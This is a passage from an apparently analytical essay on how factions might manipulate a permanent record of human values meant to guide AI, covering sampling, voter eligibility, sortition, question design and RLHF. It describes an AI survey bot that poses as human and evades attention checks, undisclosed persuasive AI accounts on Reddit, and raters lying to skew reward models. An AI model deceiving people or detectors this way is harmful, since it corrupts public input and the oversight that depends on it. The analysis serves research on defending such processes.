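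Dai doubted that people would think well without competition, which may have spread good habits of reasoning in the first place. He guessed that bad deliberation would reduce the future's potential value by more than half, while Christiano guessed about 20%, half of it from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid. Christiano thought those mistakes would do damage mainly by getting locked in, and he leaned towards restricting some kinds of binding commitment. A permanent snapshot would be that kind of commitment.

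An organiser who goes ahead anyway needs a rule that campaigners can follow and inspectors can check. Disclosure is one such rule, but it only partly protects people from persuasion. People in the open conversation about basic income could see that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and their views still shifted. Orchinik and Rand also told some participants which side the AI would take, but this had no measurable effect beyond that of the general warning.

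A ban on false claims would be fairly easy to enforce, since Hackenburg and colleagues already check claims automatically, but a campaigner can still mislead people by carefully selecting true ones. Limiting AI to human speed and message length would bring it down to the level of a good debater, but it could still hold millions of conversations at once.

Letting the other side reply looks more promising. Bernard Manin, in *Political Deliberation & the Adversarial Principle*, argues that free speech and a diverse public don't guarantee that people hear opposing arguments, so someone has to arrange it. He proposes holding debates separately from electoral competition. An organiser could require that anyone who has talked to a faction's AI also hears a reply before answering. Some political theorists object that people with strong preferences and plenty of money easily take over such forums.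 Also, none of the experiments above included a reply, so nobody knows how much of the 21 points would remain after one.

The organiser could instead ask people again some weeks later, or average their answers over a period. This would remove much of the effect of a last-minute campaign, but it would not distinguish manipulation from open persuasion. The effect of the Hong Kong chatbot, which hid its purpose, lasted two weeks, while the effect of Perry's advertisements, which hid nothing, disappeared within a week.

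The most workable rule would probably combine several of these, requiring campaigners to identify themselves and their AI systems, make no false claims and give others a chance to reply. It would still permit the argument Dai feared most, a wrong one that nobody can answer in time.

Enforcement would also have to be quick. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran 34 undisclosed AI accounts on a Reddit debate forum and posted more than 1,500 comments, some tailored to a user's apparent age, sex and politics. The experiment was over by the time moderators and users objected. If a similar campaign were discovered after a cutoff, the organiser would need the power to discard the affected answers and ask again. The faction that had gained from those answers would have a strong reason to insist that the date was final.

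## Choosing whose values are counted

A faction that controls the sampling frame can change the result without persuading anyone. Suppose 60% of a country's people live in region A and 40% in region B. A view has 40% support in A and 70% in B, which makes 52% overall. If the organiser's list gives B only 30% of the places, the snapshot records 49%, and a majority view appears to be a minority one.

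If b is region B's share of the people on the list, recorded support is

$$0.4\,(1-b) + 0.7\,b = 0.4 + 0.3\,b$$

This falls below half once b is less than one-third. The 0.3 is the difference in support between the regions, so changing the mix has no effect where regions agree and a large effect where they disagree sharply. A faction that can target individuals needs to remove fewer people. Of every 100 people in the example, 52 support the view and 48 don't. A faction that removes people from region B at random has to remove more than 10 to turn the majority against the view. If it knows who the supporters are, it has to remove only 5.

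An organiser who notices the imbalance can correct it by multiplying each answer from B by 40/30 and each answer from A by 60/70. This restores the 52% if the people on the list in each region think like the people missing from it. The organiser also has to know the true shares, which depend on who belongs to the population.

### Who is eligible

Arbital gives mainly practical reasons for starting CEV from everyone now alive. The boundary is simple, it includes everyone who might otherwise obstruct the project, and it is a Schelling point, an obvious choice that people could settle on without long negotiation. Young children and uncontacted tribes can't obstruct the project, but Arbital includes them because they will live in the resulting future and because it seems unfair to ignore living people for being powerless.

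A commenter on the same page doubted that this boundary is as obvious as it looks, and imagined five people arguing about it. Alice wants equal weight for each living person. Bob wants to include every creature whose wishes an AI could work out. Carol, who is rich, wants to weight people by their present influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, wants to count all humans who have ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count future generations. Carol and Evelyn each favour a rule that would help people like themselves. Factions could choose principles for the same reason before a cutoff, and bad faith would be hard to prove because each principle is defensible.

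Children are the largest group of living people whose inclusion is disputed, since roughly three in ten people are under 18. A snapshot limited to adults would cover fewer than half of Niger's people and more than four-fifths of Japan's, so it would give ageing countries extra weight. It would also mean that a ten-year-old lives for decades under AI systems guided by a record made entirely by other people. Parents could answer for their children, but a couple with six children would then have four times the weight of a couple with none. Any count that includes children also rewards groups with high birth rates, a worry that led India to freeze its states' shares of parliamentary seats at old census figures.

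Future people raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose the organiser gives them equal weight and expects 100 of them for every person now alive. Living people's answers then make up about 1% of the total, and whoever guesses the views of the unborn supplies the rest. Nobody can check the guess before the cutoff, and afterwards the snapshot will influence what those people come to value.

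Arbital gives three reasons for leaving out animals. People might be wrong to think that animals matter so much, animals might want things that nobody would accept after thinking about it, and people who care about animals can use their own share of influence to protect them. If nearly everyone would come to care about animals after learning more, an AI following their extrapolated values would act on that concern. A plain snapshot would miss it, even if another century of argument would turn most people against factory farming. Counting animals directly doesn't solve the problem either, because somebody has to answer for them, and a fishing company and an animal-rights group would give very different answers for a fish.

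Some people might also be excluded because of what they value. Arbital considers the possibility that most of humanity, even after extrapolation, would happily own artificial people as slaves. Its suggested safeguard lets those who contributed to the project vote to accept or reject the result of humanity's extrapolation. If they reject it, the AI runs the extrapolation again without the parts of people's thinking that would disregard everyone else if they held unchecked power. The contributors then vote on the new result, and the AI shuts down if they reject that too. In a snapshot, such a rule would give the company that built the AI a veto, and someone would have to decide which citizens are too selfish to count, a power that a faction could use to exclude its opponents.

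Digital minds, which run on computers, would make headcounts unreliable. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that mass-produced digital minds could have superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence. They could also come to far outnumber humans, because people can create AIs much faster than they can raise children (*Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*). If each copy of a digital mind had a vote, anyone who could pay for computers could buy votes. In a world of 8 billion people who split 52 to 48, the losing side could win by adding just over 320 million copies that agreed with it. It could switch them on the day before the cutoff and off the day after, much as an investor can borrow shares for the one day that determines who can vote at a company meeting.

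An organiser could divide one vote among all the copies of a mind, or give less weight to minds that closely resemble each other. But a faction could randomly vary its copies' unimportant traits, such as favourite colours and tastes in music, so that they looked like different people while still agreeing on everything the faction cared about. A strict test of similarity would also penalise human communities whose members think alike, such as monasteries. Excluding all digital minds would be easier to enforce, but if some of them turned out to have interests that matter morally, a permanent snapshot would have shut them out.

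### Who belongs to the place

People in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, have fought bitterly over a frozen list of voters. The indigenous Kanak made up about 41% of the population in the 2019 census. Most of them favour independence, while most residents of European descent oppose it, so the relative size of the two groups largely determines political outcomes. In 1972 the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, wrote in a letter that large-scale immigration of French citizens should head off the danger of Kanak nationalism, and that in the long run only a majority from outside the Pacific would prevent it.

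After deadly violence in New Caledonia in the 1980s, the French state and leaders for and against independence signed the Nouméa Accord in May 1998. It gave the territory growing powers of self-government and promised a vote on independence. To assure the Kanak that newcomers would not outvote them, it allowed only long-term residents to vote for the three provincial assemblies, which also supply the members of the territory's Congress. The parties soon disagreed about whether anybody could vote after ten years in the territory, or whether only people who had arrived by 1998, and their descendants, could ever qualify. France's Constitutional Council adopted the first reading in 1999, but Parliament amended the constitution in 2007 to impose the second, which froze the electorate.

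Excluded residents also took their case to international bodies. In *Gillot v. France* (2002), the UN Human Rights Committee accepted residence requirements for the territory's referendums because those votes concerned the self-determination of people with strong ties to it. In *Py v. France* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a ten-year residence requirement for elections to Congress, giving weight to the territory's violent history and transitional status. Neither decision concerned the 2007 freeze, and the European Court's reasoning about transitional status would be hard to apply to a snapshot meant to be permanent.

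The freeze excluded a growing share of the territory's registered French voters from provincial elections, from about 7% in 1999 to about 19% in 2023. Some of those excluded had been born there to parents who had arrived too late to qualify. In 2024 the French government proposed a constitutional amendment to admit people born in the territory and anyone who had lived there for ten years, which would have added about 25,000 voters. Opponents of independence called this basic democracy, while many Kanak saw it as a return to Messmer's plan. Riots broke out on 13 May, as the National Assembly debated the bill, and the months of unrest that followed left 14 people dead and caused more than €2 billion in damage. President Macron suspended the reform in June, and the government dropped it that autumn.

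Two years later, on 20 May 2026, Parliament voted for a narrower change that admitted people born in the territory, and 10,519 of them had registered by polling day on 28 June, according to Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *Provinciales : ces natifs qui votent pour la première fois* (2026). The Constitutional Council approved the law only a month before the election, according to Nouvelle-Calédonie La 1ère's *Élections provinciales 2026 en Nouvelle-Calédonie : où les 10 575 natifs vont-ils voter ?* (2026). The new voters equalled about 5.5% of the provisional roll of 192,552 given in Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *Provinciales : plus de 192 000 électeurs sont appelés aux urnes* (2026).

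This did not settle the larger dispute, which also concerns people who moved to the territory after 1998. The June election was the first provincial vote in seven years, and talks on the territory's future were deadlocked near the end of the campaign, according to Nouvelle-Calédonie La 1ère's *Élections provinciales 2026 en Nouvelle-Calédonie : découvrez les 24 listes* (2026).

The dispute resembles a contest over a value snapshot in that both sides had good arguments about who belonged, and each argument favoured the side that made it. But the dispute was also about land, colonial history and economic inequality, so the list of voters can't explain all the violence. The French parliament could also reopen the list, as it did in 2026. If a snapshot were permanent, people born after the cutoff would be excluded as those residents were, but no parliament could admit them.

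### Who volunteers

Even people with an undisputed right to take part may stay away. New Caledonia held its third independence referendum in December 2021, during the pandemic, and the main pro-independence parties called for a boycott. Turnout fell from 86% in the previous referendum to 44%, and the vote against independence rose from 53% to 96%. Observers did not read this as a change in opinion, but an organiser who saw only the answers would have recorded near-unanimous opposition to independence.

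Citizens' assemblies are designed to cope with unequal turnout. A few dozen or a hundred ordinary people study an issue and make recommendations. The organisers invite a large random sample of the public, and those who accept form a pool. An algorithm then draws the members at random from the pool, subject to quotas that make the assembly resemble the population. An organiser might well use an assembly for a snapshot, since its members have time to think about difficult questions. But the quotas rely on what the volunteers say about themselves.

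*Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) shows what a volunteer can gain by lying. In its example, a ten-seat assembly on climate policy reserves two seats for people who are less concerned about climate change and eight for people who are more concerned, because they make up 20% and 80% of the population. Of the 100 people who volunteer, only 4 are less concerned. A concerned volunteer who tells the truth competes with 95 others for eight seats and has about an 8% chance of being selected. One who claims to be less concerned competes with 4 others for two seats and has a 40% chance. If selected, the liar also takes a seat meant for someone less concerned.

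The numbers, which come from a real selection, imply that about 12% of concerned people accepted the invitation, compared with 2% of the less concerned. The direction of that difference is easy to guess, so a person needs no inside information to know which way to lie. Organisers also can't check an opinion as they might check an address. Flanigan and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can entirely remove the temptation to lie, because a panel that resembles the population has to give members of reluctant groups better odds of being chosen.

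Some algorithms make matters much worse. One widely used algorithm, Leximin, is meant to be fair because it raises the lowest chance of selection as far as possible. Suppose half the seats must go to religious people and half to people who trust the government. Most of the pool is secular and trusts the government. A few volunteers are secular and distrustful, a few are religious and trusting, and nobody is both religious and distrustful. To meet both quotas, a panel needs one religious distruster for every secular truster. The pool has no religious distrusters, so the secular trusters have no chance of selection. If one of them claims to be religious and distrustful, Leximin can seat one of the others, but only alongside the liar, so it picks the liar every time. A proof by Flanigan and colleagues uses a pool like this one, without the religion and trust labels.

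They then simulated false answers on data from eight real selections. Under Leximin, an individual could still gain a great deal by lying, even in a pool many times larger. Often, they only had to claim the traits that were scarcest among volunteers. Under algorithms that penalise very high chances of selection, a liar's advantage shrank quickly as the pool grew. But in all eight cases, these algorithms left at least one honest volunteer with no chance of selection. The simulations measure how much people could gain by lying and don't show how many people lie.

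Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, tried to avoid both extremes with an algorithm called Goldilocks. In its basic form, it looks for the lottery with the smallest value of

$$\frac{\text{highest chance}}{\text{average chance}} + \frac{\text{average chance}}{\text{lowest chance}}$$

The first term grows when someone is almost certain to get a seat, which is what a person who lies to be selected wants. The second grows when someone is almost certain to miss out. In most of the real selections studied, Goldilocks came close to the best possible result on both counts.

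A newer algorithm makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) compare it to drawing a panel's names from a hat and starting again whenever the panel misses the quotas. Doing this literally would take far too long, but their shortcut worked for 78 of 86 real selections. Under certain assumptions about the pool, they prove that the algorithm limits the gains from lying as well as any algorithm can. It also makes the panel as hard to predict as possible, so a faction can't easily bribe members in advance. They are making it available to assembly organisers through a website called Panelot.

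A larger pool of volunteers also helps, though it protects better against an individual liar than against a movement. If the climate assembly had 1,000 volunteers in the same proportions, one person could raise their chance of selection by lying from 0.8% to only 4.9%. But the less concerned would have only 40 genuine volunteers, so 40 liars could expect to take one of that group's two seats, and a faction with a mailing list could find 40 people. Many more people would have a reason to lie to join a snapshot assembly, because it might settle questions permanently, while present assemblies mostly give advice that governments can ignore.

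Factions could also act after a panel is drawn. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2026) studies how to choose panels that stay representative when members drop out at the last minute. The paper considers ordinary dropouts, but a faction might also threaten members until they leave, or tell its own supporters to walk out if the panel looks unfavourable.

### Who is real

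Consulting millions of people online is cheaper, but the answers may come from machines. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI system that fills in surveys while posing as a person. It is given an invented age, sex, education, income, state and party, and it stores its earlier answers so that later ones are consistent. It also imitates human reading speed, mouse movements and typing errors.

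Survey companies use trick questions to catch bots and careless people. Westwood tested the system on 20 kinds of standard attention check, 300 times each, and it passed 99.8% of the time. Some newer checks use tasks that are easy for an AI and hard for most people, such as reciting the American constitution word for word. The system declined these 97.7% of the time, as a person would. When asked to type 17 if it was human and the first digits of pi if it was an AI, it always typed 17.

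A one-sentence instruction to favour the Republicans made the AI respondent choose their candidate for the 2028 presidential election 97% of the time instead of 38%, but it still reported its assigned party. An analyst who checked whether the sample had the right mix of Democrats and Republicans would therefore have found nothing wrong. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents.

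Each completed survey cost about five cents. Suppose a snapshot lets anyone in the world answer online, and all 8 billion people answer, splitting 52 to 48. Reversing the result would take just over 320 million false respondents, as with the digital minds, but these don't have to be conscious or continue to exist after they answer. At five cents each, they would cost about $16 million, less than many political campaigns spend. AI has also become cheaper since Westwood did this work.

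The price of computing doesn't cover the hardest part of an attack, getting the false respondents accepted. Westwood generated most of the answers without going through a live survey page, and acknowledges that an attacker would also have to create accounts and have survey companies select them. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that these extra steps make a large difference. The better companies keep a history for each participant, check their devices and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Passing a single survey does not show that an AI could avoid detection there for months. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply, and two of the reply's authors have worked for or advised Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants.

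Prolific also paid for a study of how common AI respondents are, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The flagged answers were mostly poor, which suggests older scripted bots rather than AI chatbots, since chatbots did better than humans on nearly every measure of quality. In an earlier trial, the detector flagged all 125 surveys that chatbots completed and none of those from 124 humans. Westwood replied that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and won't let outsiders test its detector.

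Both sides may be right, since Westwood showed what an AI can do, while the Prolific study suggests that few people were using one this way. But faking a survey usually earns a dollar or two, which a person can get by lying without AI. A faction that wanted to fix the values of future AI systems would stand to gain far more and could start building convincing account histories years in advance. Low rates of AI fraud in paid surveys are therefore weak evidence of what an organiser should expect.

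### Random selection and identity checks

Drawing names at random from a good population register would stop most of these attacks. Volunteers and bots can't add themselves to the sample, because the organiser decides whom to approach. Westwood thinks surveys that draw home addresses at random are probably immune to his method. If an organiser draws 10,000 names from a register of 8 billion, a faction would have to add 800,000 false names to the register to expect one in the sample.

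The sample has to be large, because a permanent result leaves no chance to correct an unlucky draw. With 1,500 people, a view that truly has 52% support would come out below half about one time in 16. With 10,000, this would almost never happen. The organiser must also be unable to redraw in secret until the sample suits them. Some citizens' assemblies guard against this by publishing an anonymised list of about 1,000 possible panels and then picking one in a live public lottery. Baharav and Flanigan point out that anyone can then work out a volunteer's chances by counting the panels that include that person.

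But a random draw can only be as good as the register. In Germany, towns hold people's contact details, and assembly organisers can recruit from only a limited number of towns. Gölz, Maly and colleagues try to reduce this problem in *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*. A worldwide snapshot would have to rely on registers held by governments, some of which would be factions in the contest. People who are drawn can also refuse to answer. If those with a particular outlook refuse more often, as people who cared less about the climate did, the organiser has to go back to quotas and self-description.

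Identity checks would make false respondents much more expensive, but they can also bias the result. Hundreds of millions of people, mostly in poorer countries, have no official proof of who they are. If the checks exclude a quarter of region B and nobody in region A, B's share of the count falls from 40% to one-third, and the 52% majority becomes a tie. A faction could cause this just by arguing for strict security.

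A passport check also doesn't show who wrote the answers, since, as Westwood notes, a real person could pass it and then have an AI complete the survey. In a 2024 study he cites, 34% of participants recruited through Prolific said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. An organiser who wanted to know what people valued before AI influenced them could recruit genuine, randomly chosen citizens and still receive answers written by a chatbot.

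Neither method determines who belongs on the register, and a vote on that question would need its own list of voters. An organiser could at least calculate the result under several lists, such as adults only, adults and children, or residents with and without recent arrivals. If a view wins under all of them, factions have less reason to fight over the list. But if the result depends on the list, each faction would learn which one to fight for if the organiser published the figures before choosing.

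## Writing the questions and combining the answers

Even after the list of people is agreed, the organiser has to decide what to ask them, which answers to offer and how to combine the responses into one result. Each decision can change the result even if nobody's views change.

In the 1970s Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that had to choose which aircraft to own. Members had narrowed the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred but disagreed strongly about the rest, so the club planned to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Both men had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) reports experiments on this kind of voting, in which a group narrows its options by choosing between sets of them. Plott and Levine concluded that the club's decision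 was not an accident. In some circumstances, a person can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, though they did not know how wide that range of circumstances was.

A small example shows how an agenda can have this power. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), 23 people rank three options.

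| Ranking, best first | Number of people |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 |
| A, C, B | 4 |
| B, C, A | 9 |
| C, A, B | 4 |
| C, B, A | 2 |

In direct votes, A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. If the organiser puts A against B and then the winner against C, the final winner is C. Starting with B against C makes A the winner, and starting with A against C makes B the winner. The organiser can therefore make any of the three options win by leaving it out of the first vote.

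Voters who see this coming can vote strategically. When A meets B first, they know that A would then lose to C, so they are choosing between C and B. A majority prefers B, so it votes for B in the first round and gets it. But an organiser who expects this can still obtain any of the three results by changing the order. To get C, for example, the organiser starts with B against C and keeps A for last. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that the many theorists who had argued that strategic voting greatly reduces an agenda setter's power had considered only one type of agenda. With the wider range that legislatures and committees use, agendas have more influence, even over strategic voters.

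The organiser could avoid a series of votes by collecting full rankings and combining them in one step, but the result would depend on the aggregation rule. Under a Borda count, which gives each option two points for a first place and one for a second, C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B. Ranked pairs discards the closest of the three direct votes, A's win over B, so B wins. An organiser who has already seen the rankings can therefore pick the winner by picking the rule, as in the gerrymandering that Yudkowsky warned about.

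### Near-copies

Adding options can also change the result. In another example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52% of a group prefers a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. If the group counts only first choices, each floor gets 26% and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Under that rule, a faction can gain by splitting its opponents' option.

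Under a Borda count, a faction can gain by copying its own option. Suppose 60 people prefer X to Y and 40 prefer Y to X. Y's supporters add a slightly worse version of Y, which everyone ranks just below the original. X now gets 120 points from its 60 supporters. Y gets 60 points from those same people, who rank it second, and 80 from its own supporters, so it wins by 140 to 120. If the faction lists k versions of its option in total, and its share of the population is q, it wins when

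$$q > \frac{1}{k+1}$$

With nine versions, a faction needs support from just over a tenth of the population. This assumes that everyone ranks the versions in the same order and that X's supporters don't add copies of their own.

Instant runoff and ranked pairs don't have this weakness. An organiser could also remove near-copies by hand, but then somebody has to decide whether "protect free speech" and "do not censor" are one idea or two.

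### How AI companies have turned public input into rules

Two AI companies have already made such decisions when they asked the public how their models should behave. No faction is known to have tried to capture either exercise, and neither had a final cutoff. The exercises are useful evidence of how many choices an organiser faces, but they can't show how a faction would exploit those choices.

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that studies public participation in technology, to produce a publicly written constitution for an AI model. A constitution here is a list of principles used in training, when a model compares two possible answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by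 age, gender, income and geography. They could not match it by race because they depended on a survey company's demographic tools.

They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, since participants in earlier trials had submitted confused and off-topic statements. The team thought this would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the screening questions required more than familiarity with ChatGPT. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post on the same exercise, people qualified only if they picked generative AI both as a topic they had recently discussed with friends or family and as one they had read news about.

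Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote on one another's statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied 21 "seed" statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference, because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. This is a good argument about votes on the seeds, but a weaker one about the statements participants wrote, since the seeds were meant to show them what a suitable statement looked like.

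The public submitted 1,127 statements, which the Collective Intelligence Project alone cut to 275, using criteria agreed beforehand. It removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful statements, but also ideas that seemed irrelevant or technically impossible. One such statement was that AI should report illegal activity, which the model could not do. Moderators also removed a proposal to keep AI away from people with criminal records. These choices made sense for training a chatbot in 2023, but in a snapshot they would erase what people thought about powers that later AI systems might well have.

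Software then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. The team scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group 1}) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group 2})$$

This stops a large group from imposing statements that a smaller one rejects. Suppose one group contains 90% of participants, all of whom support a statement, while half of the other group supports it. The statement has 95% support overall but scores only 0.5. Statements needed about 0.723 to get into the constitution, so this one would fail, while one with 86% support in both groups would pass. A small faction could block almost anything if the software treated it as a separate group, and its members could try to make that happen by voting alike on many statements.

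The team chose the 0.723 threshold to match the size of Anthropic's existing constitution, not to satisfy a principle of fairness. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, and the team knew that training worked with a document of that size, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. The median statement scored 0.70, so even a slightly lower threshold would have let in more statements.

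The team also merged similar statements, such as three about racism, sexism and discrimination that became one principle. Training repeatedly picks principles from the list, so an idea listed three times comes up more often, and merging reduces its influence. But keeping every duplicate would reward whoever submitted the same idea most often, and some participants had repeated ideas only because they hadn't seen the earlier versions. Anthropic admits that duplicates might have reflected majority opinion better and is not sure it made the right choice.

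Finally, the team reworded the surviving statements as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Two or three people did much of the sorting and merging independently and then settled their differences. The team published its data and code, so outsiders can recalculate the result with a different threshold or merging method.

The finished constitution shared roughly half its ideas with Anthropic's own but put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. It left out the most contested questions. Neither a statement putting the common good above individual rights nor one putting individual liberty above collective welfare had enough support across the two groups to be included. Huang and colleagues also let the model decide what to do when accepted principles conflict. If an organiser built a snapshot this way, the record would not settle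 the questions factions cared about most, and they would turn their attention to the custodian.

Even an accepted principle may have little effect. The team trained its model on the same test requests it used with Anthropic's constitution, and some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of them. Anthropic says this was probably a mistake. A faction could do the same deliberately by accepting a principle it disliked and then choosing training examples where the principle never mattered.

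For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of a set of requests, rather than to write rules. OpenAI chose the requests and its models wrote the answers, three of the four being meant to represent different realistic opinions. Participants also explained their rankings and could write their own criteria, but they could rank only the answers they were given. They had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

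OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, by having an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. This is weaker evidence of support for the Spec than it appears, because the model had already learned from data on human preferences, and that training may explain some of the agreement. OpenAI also acknowledges that a different model might interpret the Spec differently.

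Where people disagreed with the model, OpenAI turned their rankings and explanations into proposed changes to the Spec. In one version, an AI model wrote proposals and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In another, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, and picked up subtleties the automated process missed, such as how people wanted a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. Rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy were the hardest to change.

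The reviewers had good reason not to simply follow the rankings, because participants had judged one conversation at a time, while OpenAI also had to consider dangers such as political manipulation on a huge scale. But such a review would also let an organiser veto answers it disliked. OpenAI never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

A follow-up from January 2026 makes that translation easier to check. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected the public's rankings of answers to contested requests, along with explicit criteria for judging them. Anyone can read the criteria to see why people preferred an answer, and scores based on them predicted held-out rankings. OpenAI also treats the Spec as an evolving document, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, so it can correct a bad summary of public opinion in the next version.

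### Strategic answers

People who know how the organiser will combine the answers may be able to get a result they prefer by lying. Under the Borda count above, C beat B by 25 points to 24. If two of the nine people who ranked the options B, C, A had pretended to rank C last, C would have lost two points and B would have won.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that changing the voting rule cannot fully remove this problem. If a rule picks a single winner from three or more options, each of which can win, then either one fixed person always gets their favourite or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting what they want. A rule under which nobody ever gains this way is called strategyproof.

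The theorem assumes that people might rank the options in any order. Strategyproof rules become possible when preferences have a simpler structure, such as when everyone has an ideal point on a scale and wants the result as close to it as possible. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people rate an AI's answer from 0 to 10. Two of them rate it 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. The average is 5 if the third person answers honestly, but it falls to 4, closer to the 3 they want, if they give a 0 instead. The median is 6 either way, and in general people can't bring the median closer to their ideal by exaggerating.

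The median also ignores strong feelings that are genuine. If three people honestly value a policy at 0, 0 and 9, the average is 3 and the median is 0. An organiser who wants to know how much people care has to give weight to how strongly they say they feel, which gives people a reason to exaggerate.

People would also find it harder to answer strategically if they didn't know the rule for combining answers or how others had answered, because they couldn't easily tell which lie would help. Conitzer and colleagues doubt that anyone can rely on people being uninformed. If a snapshot's rule were secret, the organiser could also choose it after seeing the answers.

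### Strategic answers in AI training

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the most common way of training AI systems on human preferences. People compare possible AI answers, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices and trains the AI to score well on it.

When the comparisons come from people who disagree, RLHF also acts as an aggregation rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) notes that it often amounts to a Borda count, even when its designers mean to stay neutral. Near-copies could therefore skew the result here too, because an AI often produces several nearly identical answers.

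Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that two existing RLHF methods designed for people with differing preferences are not strategyproof. An example using numbers from their proof shows how a rater can gain by lying. Suppose one rater cares only about brevity and another only about warmth. Answer P is fairly brief and fairly warm, so it is worth ½ to each. Answer Q is very brief but cold, so it is worth ¾ to the first rater and nothing to the second. A method that maximises total value chooses P, whose total is 1. But suppose the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity. P then appears to be worth nothing to her, which lowers its total to ½, and the method chooses Q, whose total is still ¾. She gains ¼, the other rater loses ½, and the true total falls from 1 to ¾.

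One strategic rater can do far more damage than this. For one of the two methods, Kleine Buening and colleagues constructed a case where a single rater strongly disagrees with all the others and pretends to care a great deal about a feature that matters to nobody. This pulls the AI towards answers that suit the liar, and the resulting model can give the group almost no benefit where the best model would have given nearly the maximum. The harm is limited because their model caps how strongly anyone can feel. This is also a worst case, so we can infer little from it about how much damage a typical liar would do.

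Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k raters, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best possible policy, unless preferences or policies have some special structure. The reason comes from earlier work by Gibbard and Satterthwaite. A strategyproof method may have to follow one fixed rater, whom everyone else may oppose, or choose between two fixed options, both of which may be nearly worthless.

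They therefore propose a compromise based on the median. The method estimates separately how much each rater values each feature of an answer, such as brevity or warmth, and takes the median for each feature. Because these estimates are uncertain, it chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic plausible medians. A rater can gain at most a little by lying, and this possible gain shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons. The method works only if the AI can adjust each feature independently, so that making an answer briefer never limits how warm it can be.

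The cost is accuracy. If d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons that each rater makes, the loss compared with the best policy is at most roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The first term comes from using the median instead of the average. It shrinks as the number of raters grows, but only if the median and average converge, which they won't if a minority cares much more than everyone else. The second term comes from errors in estimating what each person wants, and it grows with the number of raters. With ten times as many raters, each would have to make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep that term the same. The real loss may be much smaller than this upper limit, but the guarantee would be of little use for a snapshot of millions of people who each answered a few dozen questions.

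### When ordinary training rewards honesty

A result from August 2026 is more encouraging about ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's comparisons without tracking who made them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proved that, under certain conditions, the trained model has the same average effect on each person's welfare as a lottery that picks one rater at random for each question and follows that rater's choice.

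If raters also always choose the answer they prefer, the training amounts to a separate vote on each question. A rater can say only which of two answers is better and so cannot exaggerate. Lying makes the AI more likely to give the answer the rater likes less, so the method is strategyproof.

Real raters are less consistent than this. Someone who slightly prefers an answer might choose it 60% of the time, while someone who strongly prefers it might choose it almost every time. The first person can then gain by always choosing it, which makes a weak preference look strong. The proof also assumes an AI can describe each person's preferences as a weighted sum of known features. If the features leave out something people care about, the guarantee covers only an approximation of what they want.

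The AI must also face the same mix of questions in use as in training, and a snapshot would have the most trouble meeting this condition. Later AI systems will face questions that nobody asked before the cutoff, and will have to infer the answers from earlier answers. A rater who can guess how they will do this might answer a minor question dishonestly to influence the answer to a more important one.

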